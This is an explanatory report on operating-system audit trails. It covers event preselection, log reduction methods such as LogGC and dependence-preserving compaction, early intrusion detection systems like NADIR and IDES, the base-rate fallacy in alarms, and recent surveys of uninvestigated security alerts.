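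The trails also left out the contents of files. They could show that someone had modified a password file, but not whether the change had created a security hole. Some detection programs checked the file itself, but by then it might have changed again.

Smaller omissions made the records hard to interpret later. HP-UX, UNICOS and Solaris identified users by number, so a reader needed the machine's current list of accounts to find the name. A Solaris record might give a file's alias instead of its real name, which can defeat selection by object. Solaris also recorded a program's name only when the program started, so if an administrator switched recording on later, the trail did not identify the program. One researcher had to read the name from the kernel's memory. This is awkward for sites that plan to record very little until they have a suspect.

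On HP-UX, certain trusted programs, including the login program, wrote a short summary of what they did, and some suspended the recording of their own system calls to save space. Price considered this suspension risky because it relied on the programs having no flaws. An attacker who took control of one could act while the ordinary recording was off.

The systems recorded too much of some things and too little of others. Solaris could record 239 kinds of event, but USTAT, a version of STAT built for Solaris, used 28 of them. A site that recorded only those 28 would still have a large trail, because they include file opens, which Brown expected to make up most of the volume.

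Administrators also had trouble finding out what they were selecting. Price found that none of the manuals fully explained what triggered each event. The Solaris event for remote logins, for example, covered logins to the machine from elsewhere, but not its own users' logins to other machines.

### What administrators chose

The effort of tuning put many administrators off. In *Re: Audit trails*, a message to an intrusion detection mailing list, Archibald (1996) quotes another member, Tim Walding, on AIX, IBM's version of Unix. Walding thought its auditing was quite good and could show which commands a user ran and when, but wrote that almost no one used all of it because it gave too much information and could noticeably slow the system. This is one person's impression, though it comes from someone who liked the product. Archibald, who worked at Sun, did not dispute it and replied that other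 kinds of Unix could produce the same records.

An article on the security company Symantec's website similarly says that administrators avoided kernel auditing because they feared it would use too much processor time, lacked disk space, and had no time to read through the output. Preselection can help with all three problems, but someone has to spend time working out what to select.

Lindqvist and Porras found that operators without good analysis tools mostly either recorded nearly everything and copied it to other storage in case an investigator ever needed it, or did not audit at all.

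Few people chose the middle course of recording only some events, perhaps partly because nobody had agreed on which ones. Pomeranz blamed the slow adoption of Solaris auditing on a lack of clear recommendations about which events were useful and which were noise. When CIS set out to write some, the most contentious question was whether to record the creation, reading, writing and deletion of files. Sun advised against it because of the volume, whereas the Defense Department's guidelines required at least failed attempts to be recorded. CIS left all four off by default so that people who followed its advice would not suddenly run out of disk space. Pomeranz preferred to record everything except reads if there was enough disk space.

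A group of specialists had agreed on the CIS settings, which left out nearly all file access. With these settings, the small server that ran Pomeranz's two-person business still produced about 120 MB of audit data a month, or 4 MB a day. Pomeranz expected a busier machine to produce perhaps ten times as much. Even if the added arguments and environment settings made each record 1,000 bytes long, the busier machine would produce 40,000 records a day. Reading them at one second each would take 11 hours, more than a reviewer's working day.

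### The events nobody selected

The National Computer Security Center objected to preselection because it is very hard to predict which events will matter later, and the loss from not recording them is "impossible to determine". Brown's advice to exempt common libraries shows the difficulty. The exemption is sensible for years, until a site discovers malicious code planted in a library. Investigators then need to know which programs loaded it, but the trail has no record of those loads.

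These events also go unnoticed in a full trail if nobody can read it. Lindqvist and Porras remark that a violation recorded in so much data is often "secure from discovery". The Center accepted part of this argument. It called analyzing a total trail difficult and time-consuming, and concluded that administrators need a way to select events, before or after recording.

An unread record can still help after an incident, but an event that the system did not record is gone for good. Unread records are useful only for as long as the site keeps them, so a site that overwrites its trail after two days may be better off with a small selection that it can keep for years.

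Spot checks can also give an upper limit for the loss that the Center thought impossible to determine, because on watched days the system records what the standing selection leaves out. If a year of spot checks turns up no misuse, the site can be fairly confident that there were fewer than about 30 acts, provided its reviewers would have recognised one. If there had been 29, spread across separate fortnights or different groups, the chance of missing them all would have been 0.9²⁹, or just under 5%. That limit is loose, since a single act can do great damage. It also covers only the kinds of misuse that reviewers already know to look for, and the Center was worried about events whose importance nobody had yet recognised.

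## Cutting down a trail already recorded

A site that records everything does not have to guess which events will matter, but an administrator still has to find the few relevant records among millions. Post-selection means finding them by query.

Researchers have also developed methods that shrink the trail by deleting or merging records. Querying leaves the trail unchanged, so a reviewer who asked the wrong question can ask another, but they cannot retrieve a deleted record any more than one the system never wrote.

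### Queries and reports

The TCSEC does not mention software for reducing a trail, but Brown thought the C2 clause implied it. Without such software, an administrator who suspected a leak would have to switch on all recording and read the output one user at a time, starting with the least trusted. Brown's reduction tool used a database query language to find records and a report generator to lay them out and translate the system's numeric codes into readable text.

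Brown's example is a request for all failed file accesses by three users between 0600 and 1200 that day. In SQL, the standard language for databases, an administrator could write it like this:

```
SELECT time, user, object FROM todays_trail
WHERE event = 'file access' AND outcome = 'failure'
  AND user IN ('user1', 'user2', 'user3')
  AND time BETWEEN '06:00' AND '12:00';
```

Suppose the day's trail holds 144 million records, as on Schaufler's busy IRIX server. If the load is even, 36 million of them fall between 0600 and 1200. If one in a thousand is a failed file access, 36,000 remain, and if the three users are among a hundred equally active ones, they account for 1,080 of those. At one second per record, a person could read the 1,080 in 18 minutes but would need 1,250 eight-hour days to read all 36 million.

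Brown wanted to test whether at least two of the three were passing data through a timing channel, which carries a message in the timing of events. For instance, one user might lock a file or leave it free at agreed moments, while the other tries to open it and counts a failure as a one and a success as a zero. The report would then list failures at oddly regular times. But the administrator must already suspect these three people and this morning. A report on the wrong users would have been just as short and contained nothing of interest.

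Brown adapted the tool to the security officer who would use it. On a mainframe whose officer was not a programmer, the officer would choose from predefined reports, and the database would index event types so that it could retrieve failures directly. On a large minicomputer, where the officer was usually a system programmer, the tool would expand the coded tape into readable text, and the officer could write any query or open the trail in an editor. For a small machine that sent its trail to a personal computer, Brown proposed menus, because the officer might not want to learn a query language. The mainframe and menu designs are easier to use, but they limit the officer to queries the vendor anticipated.

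The officer also has to trust the tool, since a program that leaves out some records without warning produces a report that looks complete. Brown counted reduction tools as part of the TCB. The National Computer Security Center thought they did not have to be part of it, and recommended only that the vendor control changes to them as strictly as changes to the rest of the system.

### Compression

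Compression makes the file smaller but leaves every record in it. Wee's command logs shrank 8- to 12-fold. The 85-day log from tallac then took up 1.3 MB, but at 200 bytes per uncompressed record it still contained about 80,000 records, or 22 hours of reading.

The Center listed the costs and benefits in similar terms: the machine spends time compressing and expanding the data, and saves storage and writing time. For a small site this may solve the storage problem. A client machine that writes 5 GB a day produces 940 GB in 188 days, the average time that intruders went unnoticed in 2014, and a tenfold compression would bring that down to 94 GB. (Trails of file accesses may compress better or worse than Wee's trails of commands.)

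Xu and colleagues estimated that a bank with 200,000 computers would collect about 17 million GB in half a year, even at only 0.5 GB per computer per day. Searching is slow at that scale. *On the Forensic Validity of Approximated Audit Logs* (Michael, Mink and colleagues, 2020) cites a case in which a simple query for the cause of an event could take days. Investigators of an ongoing break-in cannot wait that long, so researchers looked for records to remove.

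### Ten records and three ways to shrink them

Most of the newer methods turn the trail into a provenance graph, as SPADE and CamFlow do. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Inam, Chen and colleagues, credits this technique with much of the renewed interest in auditing. Every program, file and network connection is a point in the graph, and every record is an arrow that shows which way information flowed. If an investigator finds a suspicious file, a backward trace follows the arrows back to where the file came from. A forward trace then finds everything that origin could have affected.

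Brown had suggested a related approach for class B3, where the TCB is small and well specified. A system could record only certain events, and a "reduction" tool would later expand the trail by working out everything in between. But the newer methods keep only what backward and forward traces need, and nobody can restore the rest.

An invented trail shows the difference. In the morning a clerk opens the payroll file in a spreadsheet program, saves a summary, and leaves the program running. Late that night someone at the clerk's machine updates the summary, and someone then opens it in a viewer.

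| Record | Time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:01 | spreadsheet reads payroll |
| 2 | 09:02 | spreadsheet reads payroll |
| 3 | 09:05 | spreadsheet reads payroll |
| 4 | 09:06 | spreadsheet writes summary |
| 5 | 09:07 | spreadsheet writes summary |
| 6 | 23:40 | spreadsheet reads payroll |
| 7 | 23:41 | spreadsheet writes summary |
| 8 | 23:50 | viewer reads summary |
| 9 | 23:51 | viewer reads summary |
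| 10 | 23:52 | viewer reads summary |

**Garbage collection.** Programming languages reclaim memory that a program can no longer reach. *LogGC* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) applies this idea to audit trails by deleting records of events that cannot have affected anything that still exists. Its program works backwards through the trail from the files and processes that exist now. It keeps the record of a write to a file if the file, or something that depends on it, still exists. It then also keeps the records of everything the same process read before that write.

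Suppose both programs have closed and both files remain. The viewer wrote nothing, so LogGC deletes records 8, 9 and 10. It keeps record 7 and the six earlier records because the summary still exists. None of the seven remaining records shows that anyone looked at the summary.

**Merging repeats.** In slides for a talk, Hossain (2018) starts from a simple rule, which is to merge a record with the one just before it if the two are identical. This fails on a busy machine because records from other programs come in between. Xu and colleagues ignore unrelated records. Take two records e₁ and e₂ of the same type, in which information flows from u to v, and let each have a start time s and an end time t. Their program merges the two if

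- no information flows into u between t(e₁) and t(e₂), and
- no information flows out of v between s(e₁) and s(e₂).

The merged record runs from s(e₁) to t(e₂). When a program reads a file twice, u is the file and v is the program, so the records merge if nothing changed the file and the program wrote nothing between the two reads.

Records 1, 2 and 3 meet both conditions and merge into one record covering 09:01–09:05. The two morning writes also merge, because the spreadsheet read nothing between them. Record 6 cannot join the morning reads because the spreadsheet had written to the summary at 09:06. Record 7 cannot join the morning writes because the spreadsheet had read payroll again at 23:40. The viewer's three reads merge, which leaves five records.

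Hossain, Wang and colleagues argued in *Dependence-Preserving Data Compaction for Scalable Forensic Analysis* that the second condition is stricter than necessary. Nobody changed payroll during the day, so the read at 23:40 could not give the spreadsheet any new information. Their program looks beyond the two records and their immediate neighbours, and drops an access if it adds no new origin to what the reader already depends on. The four reads of payroll become one record, the three writes become another, and the viewer's three reads become a third. If someone had altered payroll at noon, the program would have kept the read at 23:40 separate.

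| Method | Records left | What they contain |
|---|---|---|
| LogGC | 7 | records 1 to 7 unchanged, nothing about the viewer |
| Xu and colleagues | 5 | payroll read 09:01–09:05 and 23:40; summary written 09:06–09:07 and 23:41; summary viewed 23:50–23:52 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 | payroll read 09:01–23:40; summary written 09:06–23:41; summary viewed 23:50–23:52 |

With three records, an investigator can still trace the summary back to payroll and forward to the viewer. But the records no longer show the number of accesses, which gave a clue to how much of the file the program read. Someone who glanced at one page may leave the same record as someone who went through the whole file. A reviewer also cannot tell from a single record running from 09:01 to 23:40 whether the spreadsheet accessed payroll at night, which might be the most suspicious fact in the trail. Hossain and colleagues'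 log format can even omit the repeats entirely, leaving only the 09:01 access.

They also offer a more aggressive version that preserves only the links from original sources, such as network connections and files that existed from the start. If three programs read the same file and then each write to a second one, this version keeps the first program's write and drops the other two, because those add no new source. An investigator can still trace how an intruder got in, but the trail shows only one of the three programs that changed the second file.

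### How much the methods save

LogGC's results depended heavily on changes that Lee and colleagues made to the programs themselves. They tested it on one day's trail from each of five users' machines, and on a simulated auction website with 240 users. The table shows the average share of records left as they added each technique to the ones before:

| Technique added | Five users' machines | Auction server |
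|---|---|---|
| Basic garbage collection | 86% | 99.99% |
| Splitting each program's work into tasks | 40% | 98% |
| Ignoring the deletion of temporary files | 24% | 96% |
| Dropping what an application's own log repeats | 8.5% | 90% |
| Tracking individual database rows | 7.1% | 2.7% |

The basic method works poorly on programs that run for a long time. When a browser saves a file, the file might depend on any page the browser has loaded since morning, so LogGC has to keep the records of all of them. Lee and colleagues therefore altered programs to write a marker whenever they started a new task. For the MySQL database, they inspected about 40 places in the code and altered 15. They regarded this as a small, one-time effort, but Hossain and colleagues point out that an enterprise may run hundreds of programs from many vendors. The fourth technique also saves less space than it seems to,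 because the site must now keep the application's log as well.

Xu and colleagues' method did not require modifying programs. They tested it on a month of data, more than 10 billion events, from 31 computers at a corporate research laboratory, 18 running Linux and 13 running Windows. Merging alone cut the data 2.27-fold on average (2.63 on Linux, 1.61 on Windows). They then also merged records within bursts of activity by a single program, such as a scan of every file in a directory, which lost some precision about what happened within the burst. This step, together with removing temporary files and special system files that carry no information between programs, raised the reduction to 4.35-fold. Merging within bursts introduced false links into 0.2% of trace results, compared with 13.9% for a cruder method that merged everything within a fixed period.

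Hossain and colleagues re-created Xu's merging rule and compared it with their own on 107 million events. The events came from two desktops in a US defence research exercise, in which a team staged attacks, and from three servers in their own laboratory. Each trail covered one to two weeks. One desktop's million daily records would take 35 working days to read, and the last column below shows how long they would take after each reduction.

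| Method | Average reduction in records | Working days to read one desktop's day |
|---|---|---|
| Xu's rule, Xu's data | 2.27-fold | 15 |
| Xu's rule, Hossain's data | 1.8-fold | 19 |
| Xu's rule with bursts, temporary and special files | 4.35-fold | 8 |
| Hossain, full dependence | 7-fold | 5 |
| Hossain, sources only | 9.2-fold | 3.8 |
| LogGC with altered programs, users' machines | 14-fold | 2.5 |

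In every row, one day's records from one desktop take more than a day to read. But the reduction does speed up an investigator's search for a specific answer. After reduction, Hossain and colleagues could hold a two-week trail of 72 million events in 111 MB of memory, and a backward trace followed by a forward one took about a millisecond on average.

Published reductions in file size are larger and easy to misread. Hossain and colleagues made their files 35 times smaller on average, but a compact format that dropped no records accounted for a factor of 8. According to an abstract on the research portal CPS-VO, the NodeMerge method increased storage capacity by up to 75.7 times, the best result among several kinds of workload.

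Merging would also shrink a C2 trail less than these figures suggest. Hossain and colleagues merge only reads, writes and the loading of program code, not program starts, deletions or permission changes, so Wee's logs of commands and logins would not shrink at all. A C2 trail records file opens but not the reads and writes that follow. On Hossain and colleagues' servers, a program opened the same file or connection about twice on average, and made three to five reads or writes after each opening. Merging repeated opens would therefore roughly halve the records of file opens.

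### How much evidence survives

Each group tested its method on staged attacks. Lee and colleagues ran eight scenarios, including a phishing email and the theft of classified files. Traces on the reduced trail gave either the same graph as the full trail or a smaller one without irrelevant links. Hossain and colleagues traced five attacks and found the same programs, files and connections with and without reduction. They also proved mathematically that their method preserves the results of both kinds of trace.

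Michael and colleagues objected that such tests give a yes or no answer to a question that the researchers chose themselves. A real investigator might ask something else. They proposed scoring a reduced trail by the share of records it retains, and gave three versions of the score for different adversaries:

- Lossless: every deleted record counts as a loss, because an adversary might signal through the timing of ordinary operations.
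- Causality-preserving: only records that show a flow of information count.
- Attack-preserving: only records connected with the attack count, so a method may delete as much routine activity as it likes.

The lossless score is needed for the timing channel that Brown's query was meant to find, because that channel carries its message in repeated accesses and the gaps between them, and merging removes both.

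Michael and colleagues applied LogGC's basic method, Xu's rule and both of Hossain's versions to six attack scenarios. Xu's rule kept all the records that show a flow of information, but saved less space. The methods shrank the trail by as much as 93.7% and left as little as 7.3% of the evidence of the attack. If both figures come from the same test, the method did little better than deleting 93.7% of the records at random, which would leave about 6.3% of the evidence.

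These scores are consistent with Hossain and colleagues' results because the two groups counted different things. If an intruder's program reads a file a thousand times and the reduced trail keeps one of those records, 99.9% of the evidence is lost by Michael's count, but a trace still finds the program and the file. A trail with a higher score can also be less useful. In the payroll example, LogGC keeps seven of ten records but loses the viewer, while Hossain's method keeps three and loses no program or file, so Hossain's trail is better for finding out who looked at the summary.

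Michael and colleagues also built their own method, LogApprox, to meet the attack-preserving standard. File accesses made up 89% of the events in their data. LogApprox learns the names of the files each program normally uses and deletes the records of those accesses. It keeps every record of one program starting another or using the network. In their scenarios, it kept all the records that identified the attack and reduced the trail about as much as the earlier methods did.

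LogApprox should work well against an outsider whose program touches unusual files, but it looks much weaker against an insider. A payroll clerk who opens the payroll file to sell its contents does what the payroll program does every day, so LogApprox would probably learn the access as normal and delete it. LogGC has a similar gap. In Lee and colleagues' tests, it deleted all 76,015 records of a PDF viewer, because viewing a document changes nothing on the machine. A person who reads a secret document on the screen and copies it out by hand would leave no record in the reduced trail.

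Olegård and Axelsson (2024), in *When is logging sufficient?*, note that researchers have mostly filtered conventional logs, which were not designed for security, and have rarely asked what a system should log. They propose a logging system modelled on bookkeeping. Olegård (2025), in a longer article with the same title, also discusses models like Bishop's and lists the difficulty of building them as a drawback. LogGC's markers are a small step in the direction Olegård and Axelsson recommend, because an altered program records which task it is working on, so investigators no longer have to guess it.

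### Which questions remain answerable

Wee's script for counting each user's commands also reduces the audit trail. Unlike merging, it keeps the counts but loses the order of events.

| Question | Compressed trail | Xu's merging rule | LogGC | Wee's counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where did this suspicious file come from? | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Who opened the payroll file? | yes | yes | only if the program then wrote something that lasted | no |
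| How many times? | yes | no | for the records that remain | only how often each command ran |
| At what time? | yes | first and last time of each merged group | for the records that remain | only the period covered |

A site that reduces its trail can avoid most of these losses by compressing the full trail, storing it separately for as long as it can, and giving investigators a reduced copy to search. They can then quickly find the relevant program and hour in the copy and get the counts and times from the full records.

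This helps only once an investigation has begun, because a backward trace has to start from a file or program that someone has already flagged as suspicious, just as Brown's query needed three names and a morning. In the staged attacks, the researchers knew where to start because they knew which attack had taken place. On a working system, a person or a program has to notice the first sign of an attack.

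## Having a program review the trail

In the 1980s, noticing an attack was usually the job of a security officer reading a printout. *Next-generation Intrusion Detection Expert System (NIDES)* (Anderson, Frivold and Valdes, 1995) describes officers who had to "wade through stacks of printed output" and could spot only a few obvious kinds of intrusion in so much data. The three worked at SRI International, a California research institute that had been developing programs to do this reading since the early 1980s, so they had a reason to stress how badly people did it.

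At Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, auditors could only sample or skim the records, according to *NADIR* (Hochberg, Jackson and colleagues, 1992). They found many cases of misuse but had no way to tell how many they had missed. Searching old records by hand was also slow when the laboratory's Internal Security office asked about past activity.

It is especially hard to tell how much a reviewer misses by skimming. If a reviewer reads a random twentieth of the trail and finds ten suspicious records, the whole trail probably contains about 200. But if the reviewer reads only the records that stand out, the ten can't be used to estimate the total.

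Marshall (1991), in *Summary of the Trusted Information Systems (TIS) Report on Intrusion Detection Systems*, wrote that typically 95% of audit data has no security significance, and that the trick was knowing which 95% to ignore. Even an officer who knew which records to ignore would still have to read 50,000 of every million, which would take almost 14 hours at one second each.

### Exception reports from accounting records

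James P. Anderson, a consultant, made an early proposal for automating the review of audit trails in *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980). His client's IBM mainframes recorded every job for billing, and the client kept several years of these records on tape. It sent most of the audit reports drawn from them to its data processing staff. Anderson wanted security officers to get a daily report of only the unusual sessions, and a separate tool for looking up the detailed records behind any of them.

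The program would run once a day and do the following:

1. Select the records of people on a watch list. Anderson expected an office to be interested in 50 to 100 cases at a time, some of them picked at random.
2. Sort the records by user and job, and combine them into one summary per session, with the processor time, the input and output operations, the connection time, the number of characters sent to the terminal and the list of files.
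3. Compare each session with fixed limits, and with the same user's earlier sessions that involved exactly the same files.
4. Report any session outside the normal range, and any set of files that the user had not opened together before.
5. Add the session to the user's history, and drop any history with no activity for 15 days.

For the comparison with earlier sessions, the program works out the mean m and the standard deviation s of each quantity. It reports a session with value x if

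|x − m| > 2.58 s

Anderson mistakenly describes such a value as "out in the five percent range". Only about 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.58 standard deviations from the mean, and the threshold for 5% is 1.96. Anderson also gives 2.58 in the description of the program and in the layout of the history records, so the program would have used the stricter threshold.

The difference affects how much an officer has to read. Anderson's model program applied the test to four quantities. If they were independent and normally distributed, a threshold of 2.58 would flag 3.9% of ordinary sessions, and 1.96 would flag 18.5%. On a day with 1,000 sessions, that is 39 reports or 185. Real connection times are probably not normally distributed, since a few sessions last far longer than the rest, so the true rates could be higher. With a threshold of 2.58, the rate for any one quantity cannot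 exceed about 15%, because no distribution has more than 1/2.58² of its values at least 2.58 standard deviations from the mean.

For the time of day, Anderson illustrated a simpler score. It compares the number of logins in each hour of one day (A) with the number in the same hour of another (B):

score = Σ (Aᵢ − Bᵢ)²

Five sample users scored 0, 8, 11, 41 and 107, and Anderson expected the program to report the last two. The score doesn't help with people who habitually log in at all hours, since no time is unusual for them.

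Anderson expected nearly all the exceptions to be harmless, and advised officers to investigate a person further if the exceptions kept recurring. Following this advice keeps the work manageable, but an officer may then dismiss a theft that takes place in a single session. Anderson also accepted that no statistical method would catch an authorised user who took two extra records. Someone who seized control of the operating system and suppressed the recording would be "the little man who isn't there", because the trail would not show their activity.

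### NADIR at Los Alamos

Los Alamos built a program on similar lines and used it for years. An earlier attempt in 1983–84 had relied on a few rules that were mostly conjecture. Its successor, NADIR (Network Anomaly Detection and Intrusion Reporter), went into operation in 1990 on a network with nearly 4,000 users and six supercomputers. The network had four partitions for different levels of secrecy. NADIR took its data from three computers that provided services to the rest:

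| Service computer | What it recorded | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| Network Security Controller | attempts to log in | about 1 MB a day |
| Common File System | requests to save, read, copy or delete stored files | 4 to 5 MB a day |
| Security Assurance Machine | attempts to move files to a less restricted partition | about 200 events a week |

This is very little data for 4,000 people, because the service computers recorded users' requests but not the many system calls behind them. At 200 bytes a record, a day's data would still take seven or eight hours to read.

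The data also needed a lot of cleaning. The file system's logging was old and much modified. It could write several records for one request, or a garbled record when something went wrong. Hochberg and colleagues write that such mundane problems easily take up most of a researcher's time.

Every week NADIR summarised the records in one profile per user. It listed the machines the person had used and the files they had tried to open, and counted successes and failures by partition, shift, type of command, and weekday or weekend. Each profile had 147 fields, while the original records had 38. Profiling cut the file system's weekly output from over 30 MB to about a quarter of a megabyte. The laboratory also kept the original records permanently, so auditors could go back to them when a profile looked odd.

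With 4,000 users, there could be as many as 588,000 numbers to read each week, so NADIR applied expert rules to them. Every user started with a "Level-of-Interest" of zero, and each rule that matched added points. Los Alamos kept the thresholds secret, but published the form of one rule:

- if more than a certain share of a user's logins failed,
- and the user's number of logins was within a certain range,
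- then raise the user's Level-of-Interest by an amount that depends on both figures.

The lower end of the range excludes new users, who are still learning how to log in.

Some rules came directly from the laboratory's written security policy. Others came from the auditors, who relied on an undocumented mixture of knowledge, experience and instinct that took several weeks of interviews to put into rules. Testing the rules on real profiles revealed kinds of misuse that nobody had identified before.

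The auditors received a printed report each week that summarised activity on each service computer, with hourly graphs. It also listed suspicious users, ranked by Level-of-Interest, and the rules each had triggered. The auditors decided whom to investigate, sometimes interviewed the person, and filed a short report on how each case ended. Some users got a warning or lost their access, but more often the auditors helped the user correct a technical error.

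NADIR caught people who had automated their logins, which meant storing a password in a file, and people who had tried to log in with someone else's user number or from a terminal in the wrong partition. Most people it flagged had not deliberately done anything wrong. Hochberg and colleagues call the false positive rate high but acceptable as long as the list was short enough to review quickly.

They also report that in over two years nobody had found, by other means, any misuse within NADIR's scope that it had missed. NADIR also detected intrusions that security officers had staged, which is stronger evidence because the officers knew what there was to find. The lack of known misses depends on how hard people looked by other means, and NADIR was in use because reading the audit trail by hand had not worked well.

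NADIR's auditors could tolerate a high rate of false positives partly because the program made only about 4,000 judgements a week, one for each user. If it wrongly flagged 1% of users, the auditors would have 40 names to check. A program that judged every record separately would produce far more false alarms at the same rate.

But a weekly total can hide a short burst of activity. A person who copies 200 files in one afternoon has the same weekly total as a colleague who copies 40 every weekday. A weekly report may also arrive days after the damage. *A Progress Report on UNICOS Misuse Detection at Los Alamos* (Thompson, Jackson and colleagues, 1995) describes how the laboratory later extended NADIR to its Cray supercomputers, where it collected records every six seconds and aimed to report misuse within an hour.

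### Programs that learn what is normal

Smaha designed the program Haystack for Air Force computers (*Haystack*, 1988). It condensed audit trails into short summaries for the security officer. It measured about two dozen features of each session and issued a warning for each feature that fell outside the range containing 90% of the expected values (Wetmore, *Paradigms for the Reduction of Audit Trails*, master's thesis, University of California, Davis, 1993).

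Warnings of this kind are very common in innocent sessions. If there were 24 independent features, an ordinary session would trigger 2.4 warnings on average, and only 8% would trigger none. Haystack therefore weighted and combined the warnings before suggesting that a user might be, for example, leaking data or breaking in. Wetmore's colleagues at Davis had trouble finding the right thresholds when they used Haystack's algorithms in their own system.

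SRI's system, IDES, combined a statistical method with expert rules. *A Real-Time Intrusion-Detection Expert System (IDES)* (Lunt, Tamaru and colleagues, 1992) describes profiles of users, remote computers and whole systems that were updated every day. IDES raised an alarm when current behaviour departed too far from a profile or matched a known type of attack. One version monitored Sun workstations at SRI, and another monitored an IBM mainframe at the FBI.

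Rules describe known attacks, so they miss new ones. Profiles can reveal a new attack, but they also flag harmless changes in a person's work. Daily updates let a profile adapt to such changes, but a patient insider could also use them to gradually make misuse look normal. Wetmore spoke with Teresa Lunt, who led the IDES project, and reports that IDES had not been very successful at detecting intrusions because it reached too many false conclusions.

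SRI rebuilt IDES as NIDES. In one test, its statistical component had to recognise programs running under the name of a different program. It detected 101 out of 130, or 78%, with a false positive rate of 1.3%. Whether 1.3% is low enough depends on how many harmless cases there are for each real one.

### Why most alarms can be false

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a small site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. Axelsson supposes that C2 auditing there produces a million records a day, fewer than Xu and colleagues later counted on an average desktop. In the example, two attacks occur each day and leave ten records each, so 20 of the million records come from attacks.

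Suppose a program flags all 20 and also flags one in every 100,000 harmless records. That gives about ten false alarms, so only 20 of the 30 alarms are real, or two in three. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer for any set of rates:

share of alarms that are real = p d / (p d + (1 − p) f)

Here p is the share of records that come from attacks (0.00002), d is the detection rate (1) and f is the false alarm rate (0.00001). Because p is so small, false alarms will outnumber real ones unless f is also tiny.

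Axelsson grouped the records into events of ten, because an officer would investigate ten records of one attack together. The site then has 100,000 events a day, two of which are attacks. The table assumes that the program detects both attacks and that an officer takes 15 minutes to investigate each alarm. Fifteen minutes is the middle of the range that *SherAgent* (2026), a paper on investigating attacks, reported for serious alerts in a study of human analysts.

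| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Share that are real | Time to investigate them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 2 | 67% | 45 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 2 | 17% | 3 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2 | 2% | 25 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% | 250 hours |

In the last row, investigating one day's alarms takes 31 working days, and reading all million records would take 35. Investigating the alarms would be far more thorough, but one officer could not keep up with either. A full-time officer can deal with at most 32 alarms a day, which limits the false alarm rate at this site to about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the officer would spend 94% of the time on harmless events.

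Catching more attacks does little to raise the share of alarms that are real. In the first row, that share rises only from 58% to 67% when the program catches all attacks instead of 70% of them.

Axelsson thought people would start to ignore the alarms well before they ran out of time to investigate them. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time. No such experiments existed for computer security, so he was extrapolating from these studies.

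It was also uncertain whether programs could reach the rate Axelsson asked for. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, an earlier version of the article, Axelsson (1999) doubted that even programs with fixed rules could do it. The later article compares the target with published tests. The anomaly detectors had false alarm rates at least ten times too high, but a few other programs came close. One of these performed best in an evaluation for the US defence research agency DARPA. That evaluation used simulated network traffic, and detection rates fell sharply on attacks that the programs' designers had not seen.

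The example treats each attack as a single event, which understates how well a program can detect stolen accounts. An intruder who works under another person's name all afternoon may produce 50 events. A program that recognises only one in ten of them still has a 99.5% chance of catching at least one, if the detections are independent. Its designer can therefore reduce false alarms by making it less sensitive.

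A site can also raise the share of alarms that are real by running the program only on a group more likely to contain an attacker, as Anderson did with the watch list. Suppose a tenth of the users account for half the attacks. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, monitoring only this group produces ten false alarms and one real alarm a day, so 9% of the alarms are real instead of 2%. However, the program doesn't examine the other half of the attacks.

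### Relying on the verdict

The developers of these programs expected an officer to read the records behind a warning. Wetmore wrote that in practice "most administrators rely exclusively on the conclusions" of the program. Wetmore cited no survey for this, but worked with such systems and knew people who built them. Wetmore also wrote in the thesis that most sites did not examine their logs, and that many of those that did looked only for the most suspicious users.

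One reason was that few tools existed for reading the records. Vendors gave customers a way to produce a trail but left them to analyze it, while researchers concentrated on detection. Wetmore built a prototype that drew graphs much like later provenance graphs and used it to trace several simulated attacks.

An administrator who relies only on the program's verdict never looks at an attack that triggers no alarm. At Axelsson's site, a program that catches 70% of attacks misses about four a week. Yet an event without an alarm is harmless more than 99.999% of the time, because attacks are so rare. That figure would be almost as high for a program that never raised an alarm. The administrator is therefore unlikely to notice from daily experience that the program is missing attacks.

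### Alerts that nobody investigates

Large organisations now have a security operations centre, a team that responds to alerts from many detection programs at once. These programs monitor networks, email and cloud services as well as operating systems. Several recent surveys have asked such teams how many alerts they leave alone:

| Survey | Respondents | Alerts a day | Share not investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
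| Prophet Security, 2025 | nearly 300 | 960 on average | 40% |
| Vectra AI, 2026 | 1,450 | 2,992 on average | 63% |
| Ponemon Institute for Crogl, 2026 | 649 | over 4,000 on average | 63% |
| Prophet Security, 2026 | 250 | about 100 at the median organisation | 28% |

The figures for Prophet Security's first survey are in Kohgadai's *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report* (2025). Those for the second are in Kohgadai's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026) and Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026). Vectra AI's share is in Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise*, and its alert count is in TechIntelPro's *Vectra AI 2026 Report Reveals Persistent Gap Between Security Investment* (2026). BriefGlance's *AI Overload* (2026) covers the Ponemon study, which found that teams investigated 37% of their alerts.

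The companies behind all four surveys sell products for detecting or handling alerts, so they benefit from high figures. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) makes this point about Crogl, though it adds that the findings match what practitioners have said for years.

The surveys also rely on respondents' accounts of their own teams, and their questions and respondents differed. Vectra AI's figure is for alerts that remain "unaddressed", which may not mean the same as "not investigated". The fall from 40% to 28% in Prophet Security's surveys came from two different samples, so it does not show that teams improved. Its 2025 figure of 960 alerts is a mean, which a few very large organisations can pull up, while the 2026 figure of 100 is a median.

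Vectra AI's numbers imply that the average team addresses about 1,100 alerts a day. At 15 minutes each, this would take 35 full-time analysts. Few organisations are likely to have that many, so a large share of the addressed alerts probably got a quick look or an automatic response. The share that someone properly investigated may be well below 37%.

A count taken from the alert system would be more reliable, but many teams don't measure their work that way. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, finds that the number of incidents handled has been the most commonly reported measure for ten consecutive years. That number excludes alerts that nobody opened, so a team could ignore half its alerts and still report good results.

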